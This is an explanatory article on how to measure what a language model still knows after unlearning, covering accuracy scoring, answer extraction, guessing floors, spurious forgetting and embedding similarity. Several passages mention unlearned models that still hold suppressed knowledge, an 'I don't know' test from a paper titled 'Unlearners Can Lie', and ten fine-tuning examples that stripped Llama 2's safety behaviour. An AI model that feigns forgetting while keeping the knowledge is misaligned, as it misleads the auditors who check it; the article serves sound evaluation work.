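# Measuring what a language model still knows after unlearning: accuracy, semantic similarity and lexical diversity

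## What unlearning a task means and what a test has to show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen knowledge, data or a skill no longer affects it, and it should leave the model's other abilities alone. More than twenty years ago, researchers studied how to remove single training examples from a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier. From about 2016, the field drew wider attention as a way to comply with the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim widened with generative models. Developers still want to remove the influence of particular training data, but they now also want to stop a model from producing particular content, and a method can achieve either without the other.

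A language model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) hold no separate entry for any one fact, so nobody can check that a fact is gone the way a database administrator can check that a record has been deleted. Evaluators instead mostly ask the model questions and judge its answers. How much they can conclude from those answers depends on what they wanted the model to lose and why.

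### How a model answers, and how gradient ascent changes the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very probable first token, and "Darwin" should be the most probable token after it. Some decoding rules always take the most probable token. Others draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same model may word the same answer differently from one run to the next.

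The probabilities come from training. In pretraining the model processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training loss measures how badly it does. For a text of tokens x₁ … xₙ the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest and steps the opposite way: θ ← θ − λ∇L(θ), with λ as the size of the step. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance questions with their answers. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats it as the same thing as pretraining,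 because the model is still learning to predict the next token.

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, uses the same training procedure but reverses the sign of the loss. It runs on a forget set, examples that represent what the model should lose, and each step becomes θ ← θ + λ∇L(θ). These steps lower the probabilities that training raised for "Charles" and then "Darwin". Developers often add a retain set, examples on which the model should behave as well after unlearning as before. They then minimise the combined loss L(retain) − βL(forget), where β sets the weight of the forgetting.

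The reversed loss pushes the model away from one answer without pointing it to another. It also has no natural stopping point, since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent against harmful responses in OPT-1.3B, a small model. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on the forget set had climbed above 60, but the model still gave harmful responses. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only whitespace. In failed cases, the output was nonsense for both harmful prompts and ordinary questions. They found that the loss is a poor guide to whether unlearning has worked. A test therefore has to rely on the generated text, which is hard to interpret when it is blank.

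### A fact, a body of data, a skill

The target of unlearning can be a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Even then, it is unclear exactly what the target includes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

A body of data has clearer limits than a task, because someone can list the documents. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation methods on a version of TOFU with a forget set of 400 examples, a tenth of the material.

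No such list defines a skill. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove a model's ability to write Python while keeping its elementary mathematics. Their forget set was the training portion of MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. Because that set was only a sample of the skill, they tested the model on MBPP's separate test problems and on an extended version with 35 times as many test cases. Written examples of a skill can also be scarce. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used the model's own answers to MBPP problems as the forget set for coding, and grade-school mathematics as the retain set.

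The forgotten task is the task or set of questions that the developers meant to remove. It often mixes several kinds of target. Dentistry exam questions, for example, require factual knowledge, some reasoning and familiarity with the exam format, and a model that loses any one of these can fail.

### What evidence the purpose calls for

Privacy is the oldest motive for unlearning. A person who withdraws consent may have a legal right to deletion, though lawyers have not settled how far that right reaches into a trained model. If the complaint is that a company trained on the data at all, stopping the model from repeating the data does not resolve it. But the law does not always require deletion. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search results without necessarily deleting the stored information. Copyright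 holders, too, may object mainly to the copies that a model produces, and a court might accept suppression as a remedy. Even then, a developer would need to show how hard it is to extract the material by other means, not just that ordinary questions fail to elicit it.

Training data can influence a model even when the model doesn't reproduce it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model. If the company is then told to make its model unlearn that data, the model could refuse to answer every question in the dataset and still keep the general mathematical ability it gained from it.

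Safety requires at least as much, because attackers will not stop at the first refusal. They rephrase their requests and search for prompts that get around the model's training, and if they have access to the parameters, they can retrain it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning by the attacks it withstands, from behavioural suppression, which holds under standard prompts, to true forgetting, which holds even against an attacker with full access to the model's internals. The survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge.

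Changed behaviour may be enough when the purpose of unlearning is to make another task easier to learn. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, Learning With Forgetting (LWF), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*. The goal is good performance on the new task, so traces of the old task can remain in the parameters if they do not harm the new learning.

### Three claims that need separating

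Residual knowledge is knowledge of the forgotten task that is still in the model, whether or not its ordinary answers show it. Reports of successful unlearning often run together three claims:

1. The model no longer answers correctly.
2. The model no longer answers as it did.
3. The model no longer has the knowledge.

For the earlier question about *The Origin of Species*, a model that used to answer "Charles Darwin" may now answer "Darwin, the naturalist who sailed on the Beagle", which is worded differently but still correct. Another model that used to write three sentences of explanation ending in "Charles Darwin" may now write the same three sentences ending in "Alfred Wallace", which makes its answer wrong even though only the name has changed.

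A model can also stop giving correct answers without losing the knowledge behind them. One of the methods of Li and colleagues leaves the parameters unchanged. It checks the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, and when these fall in a region typical of the unwanted skill, it halts the answer and prints "Your query is not valid." In most of their experiments, performance on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80 per cent. Other methods train a model to give false or irrelevant answers. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that this adds knowledge to the model instead of removing any.

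*Reveal and Release* reports that its unlearned model solved none of the problems in the extended MBPP test on the first attempt, and presents this as near-complete removal of coding ability. The result shows that the model no longer produces working Python for those prompts, but it does not by itself show that the ability is gone.

An output-level measure is a score computed only from the text that a model generates. It can establish whether the model still answers the test questions correctly and whether it still answers them as it did before unlearning. Correct answers that neither guessing nor the retained material can explain are good evidence that knowledge remains. Wrong answers, however many, show only that these prompts did not bring it out. Dorna and colleagues point to earlier work in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.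 Brief retraining can also bring answers back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a conjecture as a general explanation: existing methods suppress the output at the last stage, while the hidden representations, the activations inside the network, retain the knowledge.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, give residual knowledge a mathematical definition. They run the same text through the model before and after unlearning and record its internal representation each time, calling the earlier one B and the later one U. A variable Y records whether the text belongs to the forget set. The mutual information I(Y;B) measures how much B reveals about Y, and it splits into a part that only B contains and a part that B and U share; I(Y;U) splits in the same way:

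I(Y;B) = I(only B) + I(shared)

I(Y;U) = I(only U) + I(shared)

Unlearning removed the part found only in B. The shared part is the residual knowledge, which should be as close to zero as possible. "Knowledge" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, because Y concerns membership of the forget set. A model might carry traces of having trained on a text without being able to answer a question about it.

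### What to compare the unlearned model with

"No longer" implies an earlier state, or at least some other model, and the choice of comparison model decides what a difference means.

The most obvious baseline is the model before unlearning. A difference from it shows that something in the procedure changed the answers. If the procedure also included fine-tuning on another task, the fine-tuning may be responsible, since models tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Comparing the unlearned model with one that had the same fine-tuning but no unlearning isolates the effect of unlearning. Jiang and colleagues use this comparison.

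With a retrained model, one trained without the forget set, the aim is to find no difference. Any difference beyond the normal variation between training runs shows that influence of the data remains or that unlearning damaged something it should have left alone. Yoon and colleagues make closeness to this model the definition of unlearning. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so a given training set leads to a distribution of possible models. Write P(unlearned) for the distribution that unlearning produces and P(retrained) for the one that training without the forget set produces. Unlearning succeeds to within a tolerance τ if

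Dist(P(unlearned), P(retrained)) ≤ τ,

where Dist is a chosen measure of distance between parameters or between behaviours. They would keep the word "unlearning" for this and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. One reply is that qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" would do as well. They accept that compromise on condition that each label comes with its own standard of evidence. The wider use of the word is probably too common by now to reverse, but the condition is a sensible one under any vocabulary.

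By this standard, the best score on the forget set is the one a retrained model would get. That may be above the lowest possible score, because a retrained model may still answer some of the questions correctly from other documents or by generalising. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training set includes people's personal photographs of the character. A language model that refuses every question about its forget set would score lower than a retrained model that gets some of them right, so it would be a poorer match.

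Few evaluators of large models have a retrained model to compare against. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the scale of the training data rules out retraining in most cases, and that outside auditors cannot access proprietary datasets. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid the problem by fine-tuning the model on invented knowledge, so only the fine-tuning has to be repeated without the forget set. Retraining without a skill is harder to define, because nobody can list the documents that taught a model to write Python, so it is unclear what to leave out. Someone who unlearns a task will therefore usually compare the result with the model before unlearning or with one fine-tuned without that task. Either comparison can show a change, but not whether the change is as large as it should be.

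Testing naturally starts with accuracy, the most direct check on whether the model still answers correctly. The next step is to compare the meaning of the answers using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), which requires a threshold for what counts as similar. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in the answers, then helps to identify a model that has collapsed into repetition. Two answers can be close in overall meaning but differ on the one fact that matters, so a check on that fact follows. The scores can then be read together. The last step is to search for hidden knowledge, which requires looking beyond ordinary answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests of this kind teach the model the material they are meant to detect.

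## Scoring accuracy and finding what it misses

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. To measure it, an evaluator chooses the questions, sets the conditions under which the model answers, extracts the final answer from each generated text, grades it, and compares the total with the comparison model's. Each step can change the score substantially even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

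### Choosing the questions

The test needs questions about the forgotten task that the unlearning procedure did not use, because gradient ascent may change only the answers to the questions it used. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports far more errors on the questions used for unlearning than on a separate forget set. The paper concludes that the forgetting mostly did not carry over to paraphrased questions.

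How far forgetting carries over to new questions depends heavily on the task. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) studied random-label forgetting, an early and simple way of removing a skill. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the correct answers to a multiple-choice task, then trained it again on the same questions with answers picked at random. They did this for 21 tasks, each cut down to two options per question. The model learned to give near-random answers to the training questions. In entailment tasks, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy also fell towards chance on new questions, but in physical common sense and science the model still answered new questions accurately, even ones very similar to those in the training set.

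Neither the number of examples nor task difficulty explained the pattern. Results with 100 examples resembled those with 1,000, and the model forgot less of an easy science exam than of a harder version. More surprisingly, a model trained on random answers to science questions kept answering other science questions correctly but began answering entailment questions at random. An evaluator who tested only the target task would have missed this damage, so the retain set needs held-out questions from several unrelated tasks.

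Accuracy also depends on the question format. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed*, true/false questions about the forgotten claims produced more errors than multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. On retained material, performance suffered most on fill-in-the-blank questions. A single average over mixed formats hides these differences and changes with the proportion of each format.

### Settling how the model answers

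Both models should get the same prompt, including any worked examples that come before the question. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Accuracy ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 per cent depending on the order. One model and five orders are too few to show much about the typical effect, but this 34-point range is larger than the changes many unlearning experiments are designed to detect.

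Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes most of the variation between runs, but the evaluator sees only one answer per question.

The limit on answer length is easier to overlook. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and changed only the maximum number of tokens the model could generate. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 51.55 per cent, and 59.2 per cent of its answers reached the limit. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18 per cent, and almost none of its answers reached the limit. Jiang and colleagues used a limit of 256 tokens when they collected the model's own answers for unlearning. That may be enough for a small model that imitates short worked examples. But if unlearning makes a model ramble, the same limit will cut off more of its answers than the comparison model's, and the drop in accuracy will look like forgetting.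 Evaluators should report what share of each model's answers reached the limit.

### From a text to a mark

An answer extraction rule picks the final answer out of a generated text so that a grader, usually a short program, can mark it right or wrong. Verma applied three such rules to the same saved set of GSM8K outputs. A rule that took the last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.37 per cent. One that accepted only a number after a fixed marker gave 87.87 per cent. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "final answer" or an equals sign, often picked up intermediate steps and gave 54.59 per cent.

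Jiang and colleagues show the model three worked examples, each ending with a phrase such as "The answer is (F)". They take whatever follows the first "The answer is" as the model's answer and count any output that departs from this format as wrong. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) follows the same common convention, and found no extractable option in 1.5 per cent of 345,600 multiple-choice responses, and in at most 4.2 per cent of any one model's responses. *ABCD* (2026) instead replaces a missing answer with a random one, and *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves it out of the calculation.

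With ordinary models the choice rarely matters, because few answers are missing. (It can. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lost 17 per cent of responses on average because its patterns could not find an answer or a stated level of confidence.) With unlearned models it can decide the result. Accuracy is a product of two quantities:

accuracy = share of answers that can be extracted × accuracy among those answers

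In an invented test of 200 questions with eight options each, the rule finds an option in 196 answers before unlearning, and 86 of these are right. After unlearning, it finds an option in only 20 answers, and 8 of these are right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Answers with an extractable option | 196 (98%) | 20 (10%) |
| Correct answers | 86 | 8 |
| Accuracy, missing answers counted as wrong | 43% | 4% |
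| Accuracy, missing answers replaced at random (expected) | 43% | 15% |
| Accuracy among extractable answers | 44% | 40% |

Accuracy has fallen by 91 per cent by the usual convention, but it has hardly changed among the answers that contain an option. Nearly all of the fall comes from the model mostly no longer naming an option.

Twenty answers are too few to show that the model still knows 40 per cent of the material, since the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. A worse problem is that the 20 may be a biased sample, because the model may still name an option only where it is most confident. Its accuracy on the other 180 would then be lower. The figures alone are compatible with anything from 8 known answers to 188. A simple check is to look up how the original model did on the same 20 questions. If it got 17 right, the drop to 8 is a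 substantial loss that does not show up when comparing 44 with 40 per cent.

Excluding responses with no extractable answer can hide damage to the model. *Do LLMs Overthink* justifies the exclusion with a manual check of 500 responses, which found that extraction failed in 1.3 per cent of cases because of contradictory answers, extreme length or endless repetition. The paper treats these as genuine faults of the model. After gradient ascent, endless repetition may be the main result, and an accuracy that excludes it would describe only the few responses that still contain an answer. The safest practice is to report the share of responses with an extractable answer, the accuracy among those responses, and the product of the two.

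### Reporting the change against the guessing floor

In the invented example, accuracy fell by 39 percentage points (43 minus 4), which is a relative fall of 91 per cent (39 divided by 43). Readers need to know which kind of figure they are seeing. Jiang and colleagues describe the changes in one of their charts as percentage points, and one of its entries for GSM8K is −61.2. That entry must be a relative change, because their model scored only 19.71 per cent on GSM8K even when they trained it on that task. Relative figures exaggerate losses when the starting score is low. A model that goes from 5 per cent to 2 per cent has lost 60 per cent of its accuracy but only three percentage points.

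Accuracy also has to be compared with the guessing floor, the score a model would get with no knowledge. A model that always picks one of k options will be right about 1/k of the time by guessing, which is 12.5 per cent with eight options and 25 per cent with four. The floor is close to zero when the model has to produce a number without being given options, as in GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues built the floor into their measures. The forget gap is accuracy after forgetting minus the floor, which was one half for their two-option tasks. The forget ratio compares the loss with the largest loss that ignorance could cause:

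forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − floor)

An accuracy of 55 per cent after forgetting gives a ratio of 0.89 if the model started at 95 per cent, but 0.17 if it started at 56. With a floor of 12.5 per cent, the invented example gives 39 / 30.5, or about 1.28. A ratio above 1 means the model has lost more accuracy than it would if it simply no longer knew the answers.

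*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses the number of wrong answers to estimate how many correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses evenly among k options makes, on average, k − 1 wrong guesses for each lucky one. In the example, the original model gave 110 wrong but extractable answers, so about 16 of its 86 correct answers were probably luck (110 / 7).

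Chance also makes it hard to tell whether a model is only guessing. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) treats a score of up to 0.35 on four-option questions as consistent with guessing. Its smallest test groups have about 184 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.032, and three standard errors above 0.25 is roughly 0.35. But a score within this limit is weak evidence that the model is guessing, because a model that knew 13 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 0.35.

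Scores also vary between training runs, and adding test questions does not reduce this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. If a score falls by five points after a single unlearning run, the seed may be the cause.

### Scores below the floor

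On the invented test, guessing would give about 25 correct answers out of 200. The unlearned model gave 8, which is more than three standard errors below that. Jiang and colleagues report falls of nearly 100 per cent in about half of their task pairs, which puts the score on any multiple-choice task among them far below chance. Ignorance does not explain such a result, because a model that doesn't know the answers but still picks options gets some right.

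One explanation is that the model no longer answers in the required format, as in the example, where 180 answers name no option. The other is that gradient ascent has gone so far that the model systematically avoids the correct answer. But the model can only do this consistently if it can tell the correct option apart from the others. In the extreme case, a model gets every question on a true/false test wrong, and reversing its answers would give a score of 100 per cent.

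A forced choice helps to show whether a model has forgotten an answer or is avoiding it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) gave 120 questions about forgotten material to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images as well as text, and told it to output one letter from A to D. The test takes the letter with the highest probability, so the model cannot lower its score by abstaining. The paper also ranks all four options by probability. If the model has forgotten the answers, the correct option should appear in each position about equally often. If it comes last much more than a quarter of the time, the model is avoiding it.

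Forced-choice scores can also mislead. Verma scored a model on MMLU by the probability of the answer letter at the first position after a chat template (the fixed text that frames a user's turn), and got 21.10 per cent. Three other methods put the same model between 75.20 and 77.20 per cent. With the template, the answer letter did not reliably appear in that position, so a capable model appeared to be guessing. Feng and colleagues scored unlearned models in two ways, by the probability of the option's letter and by the average probability of the words in the option. After brief retraining, accuracy returned to the original model's level under the first method but showed no similar recovery under the second. An evaluator should confirm that the scoring method works on the original model, and report both results where the two methods disagree.

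Giving a model an explicit way to abstain changes the lowest score an evaluator should expect. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds a fifth option, "I don't know", and asks each question about forgotten material in six prompt formats. A model that always chose this option would score zero, which is what an honest model that lacks the knowledge should get. Wrong answers also score zero, so the evaluator has to count the two separately.

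### Superficial forgetting

Jiang and colleagues found a broken format in their own experiments and called it superficial forgetting. It appeared when the model learned GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, while unlearning one of their multiple-choice tasks. Performance dropped sharply on side tasks, which the model had been trained neither to learn nor to forget, because it often reasoned coherently but then failed to choose an option.

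The paper includes three examples from a model that had learned GSM8K and unlearned qasc, a set of elementary science questions with eight options. In the first, the model had to judge the sentiment of a film review. It discussed the wording, concluded that the attitude was negative, and finished with "The answer is (6 - 2 - 2) = 2". A dentistry answer ended with the same calculation, and a psychology answer about heritability ended with 75. The marking rule counted all such answers as wrong.

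The sentiment example is the clearest, because its reasoning includes a verdict that matches one of the options, and a human marker could have given it credit. The other two are weaker evidence of intact knowledge. The dentistry answer attributes new bone to osteoclasts, which break bone down, and the psychology answer treats a question about heritability as a subtraction. Coherent text can still be wrong, so these cases should be marked again rather than automatically counted as correct.

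Jiang and colleagues think that the model picks up the most superficial difference between the task it learns and the task it forgets. This fits how the training works, because the loss covers every token of an answer, including the closing phrase. Gradient ascent on qasc answers therefore makes the model less likely to end with a letter in brackets, while training on arithmetic makes it more likely to end with a number. They advise against pairing tasks whose formats differ this obviously. They discuss the problem for side tasks, but the same explanation applies to the forgotten task, where a broken format would be mistaken for successful unlearning.

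Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured how much of an apparent loss came from answer format. They fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and asked for the answer on a specific final line. Their model based on Qwen3.6 scored 83.3 per cent in mathematics, against 92.9 for the original, but it also omitted the requested line in 18.2 per cent of answers, up from 3.3. Among answers that had the line, the scores were 95.8 and 96.0, so the gap almost disappeared. On common-sense questions, counting only answers with the line reduced the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0, and the remainder may be a real loss.

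Scores that include only well-formed answers have the sampling problem described earlier. Asking every question again in a constrained answer format avoids it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a loss of 3.0 points on common-sense questions in all 12 of the fine-tuned versions they examined, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a constrained format, they found a gain of 1.7 points instead. Testing 12 versions had not exposed the error because every test asked the questions in the same way.

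### Spurious forgetting

A model can also stop giving correct answers for reasons that a better extraction rule wouldn't fix. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance falls but the knowledge remains. They argue that the model loses task alignment, the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

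They tested this on invented people, so that they could control exactly what the model knew. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The experiment went as follows:

1. They pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This was Task 0, which taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts.
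3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, Task 1.

Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. It later rose to about 20 per cent. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers fine-tuned versions of it from different points in training for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, then tested each version on the other half. The questions were about invented people, so the first half could not teach the model the answers to the second. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100 per cent for versions from the first 150 steps and 96 per cent for the version from the end of Task 1.

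The two curves use different scoring rules. The fall is measured on the first token of the answer, while the recovery required an exact match on the whole answer. The recovery therefore met a stricter standard, so the difference favours the conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues saw similar behaviour outside the laboratory setting. Ten training examples that gave Llama 2 a new, fully obedient identity lowered its score on a safety test from 100 per cent to 0, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99. This is weaker evidence, since a model might learn the habit of refusing anew from ten examples, an explanation that the biographies rule out for facts.

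This was not unlearning, because nobody was trying to remove Task 0. But the fine-tuning in Learning With Forgetting might cause a similar fall by itself, which is a strong reason to compare its results with those of a model given only the fine-tuning.

Two papers from late 2026 explain how a model can stop giving an answer while retaining the knowledge behind it. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on invented biographies, but they split the possible answers (cities, for example) into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, though the training never showed group A again, and finally declined slowly.

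To see why, they looked at the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For each old fact a, they split the change since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

change in logits = c(t) + vₐ(t)

Here c(t) is the average change across all the old facts about the same attribute, and vₐ(t) is what remains for that fact alone. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Questions about hometowns all look alike, so training that favours certain cities for the new people favours them for everyone. The correct cities for A drop out of first place, but their order relative to one another barely changes. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the general shift towards those cities interferes, and further training removes it.

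A similar intervention worked in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Without the intervention, the model recalled the old facts again only when the new facts were arbitrary ones about invented people. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, the model did not recall the old facts until the researchers intervened. They tested only one pretrained model, and they used ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient ascent on a set of similar questions could plausibly cause the same kind of general push, but this has not been tested.

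In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long hidden knowledge lasts. They trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them in a text. This ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. Random variation in the updates caused the slow decay by gradually moving the parameters away from their old values.

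The time until the behaviour disappears is inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the time until the internal representations decay is inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Unlearning at a low learning rate may therefore leave a longer period in which the model no longer gives the answers but still retains the knowledge.

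Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. It recovered French immediately if French data was added back before the deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. In larger models that write code, the pattern appeared only in some cases. Two models with zero accuracy can therefore be very different if one was tested soon after training started and the other much later, which is a reason to report the learning rate and the number of steps with the score.

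## Comparing the meaning of answers

Accuracy only marks each answer right or wrong. Two unlearned models can both score zero even if one writes the same sentence as before unlearning with a wrong name in it and the other writes nonsense. Comparing each answer with a second text shows how far apart the two are in meaning.

ROUGE compares two texts by counting the words they share. One widely used version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference text. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about an invented novelist, Yevgeny Grimkov. The true answer is an eight-word sentence saying that Grimkov has published nine novels. One unlearned model gave the same sentence with "five" in place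 of "nine". Seven of the eight words match, so the wrong answer gets a ROUGE score of 0.875, while a correct paraphrase could score much lower. Comparing sentence embeddings can identify the paraphrase as a match, but it is less reliable for detecting the wrong number.

### How an encoder turns an answer into a vector

Many sentence encoders descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words. A typical encoder processes an answer in three steps:

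1. It splits the text into tokens.
2. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The numbers depend on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different ones next to "river" and next to "loan".
3. It averages the token vectors, number by number, into one vector for the whole text.

A ten-word answer and a hundred-word answer therefore get vectors of the same length, which is 384 numbers in several popular small encoders.

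Averaging BERT's output vectors gives a poor measure of a sentence's meaning, because BERT learns to fill in hidden words, which does not require similar sentences to have similar averages. Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych addressed this in 2019 with Sentence-BERT. They trained it on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The same encoder turned the two sentences into vectors u and v, and a small classifier predicted the label from u, v and the differences between them. Training adjusted both the encoder and the classifier to reduce the prediction errors. Another version used pairs that people had rated for similarity, and adjusted the encoder to bring the cosine of the two vectors closer to the rating.

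SimCSE, which Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen published in 2021, can do without labels. The encoder processes the same sentence twice, each time with a different random selection of its internal values switched off. This gives two slightly different vectors, u and u⁺. Training pulls them together and pushes u away from the vectors of other sentences in the batch. For each sentence the loss is

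loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, u⁺)/T) / Σ exp(cos(u, w)/T) ],

where the sum runs over u⁺ and the vectors of the other sentences, and T is a constant, usually 0.05. A supervised version uses an entailed sentence as the partner and adds a contradicting sentence to those that training pushes away.

Suppose that u has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and 0.7 with the only other sentence. The fraction is then 0.98 and the loss is 0.02, so separating the sentences further would barely reduce the loss. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same loss, because only the difference matters. This training therefore sets no absolute scale for cosines, and two good encoders can give the same pair of answers quite different scores. The common threshold of 0.8 for calling two texts similar needs to be calibrated for each encoder.

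### Calculating the cosine

The cosine of two vectors is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, since 9 + 16 = 25, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only direction counts. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, and exactly opposite vectors have a cosine of −1.

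### Choices that change the score

An evaluator has to decide how much of each answer to encode. In the earlier example of a long explanation that now ends in "Alfred Wallace", the cosine similarity between the whole answers will stay high because the explanation is unchanged. Encoding only the final statement gives the name more weight, but it requires answer extraction again, with its errors. It also fails when the final statement is a bare option letter, since "(C)" and "(F)" have no meaning to compare, but the evaluator can replace each letter with the text of its option.

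Encoders also have an input limit, and software commonly discards any text beyond it without warning. The default limit is 128 tokens for paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that Yuan and colleagues used, and 256 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The short answers in TOFU fit easily. But if two responses each contained 200 tokens of reasoning before the answer, the smaller limit would cut off both answers, and the similarity score would reflect only the reasoning.

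Long answers cause trouble even within the limit. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, extended TOFU to models that write out their reasoning. They found that the cosine of whole texts can stay high when a model repeats the same phrases, even if the main reasoning has gone. ROUGE had the opposite fault and fell when a model kept the same reasoning steps but changed their order. They therefore compared the texts step by step. With r₁ … rₘ as the steps of the reference reasoning and s₁, s₂ and so on as the steps the model wrote, the score is

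(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(rᵢ, sⱼ),

where sim is the chosen similarity measure. Each reference step counts by its closest match, wherever that match appears. Extra steps do not lower the score, so it suits a search for leftover knowledge better than a check on the quality of the text.

Yuan and colleagues replace negative cosines with zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 so that they can combine it with other measures. This slightly raises the average for unrelated texts. For example, cosines of −0.1 and 0.1 average 0, but the average becomes 0.05 when the negative value is replaced with zero.

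Averaging similarity scores over questions can hide leaked answers. If 90 out of 100 answers have a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the old answers and the other ten repeat the old answers exactly, the average is 0.19. The average would also be 0.19 if every answer scored 0.19 and none leaked anything. The evaluator should therefore report the spread of scores and read the highest-scoring answers.

The comparison also needs an upper reference point, because even an unmodified model can score below 1. In a test about real people, Yuan and colleagues list average cosines of about 0.98 and 0.99 for the unmodified Llama 3 model, probably because its answers varied a little between runs. Running the original model twice and comparing its answers shows how much of a drop from 1 is ordinary variation.

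### Similar to what?

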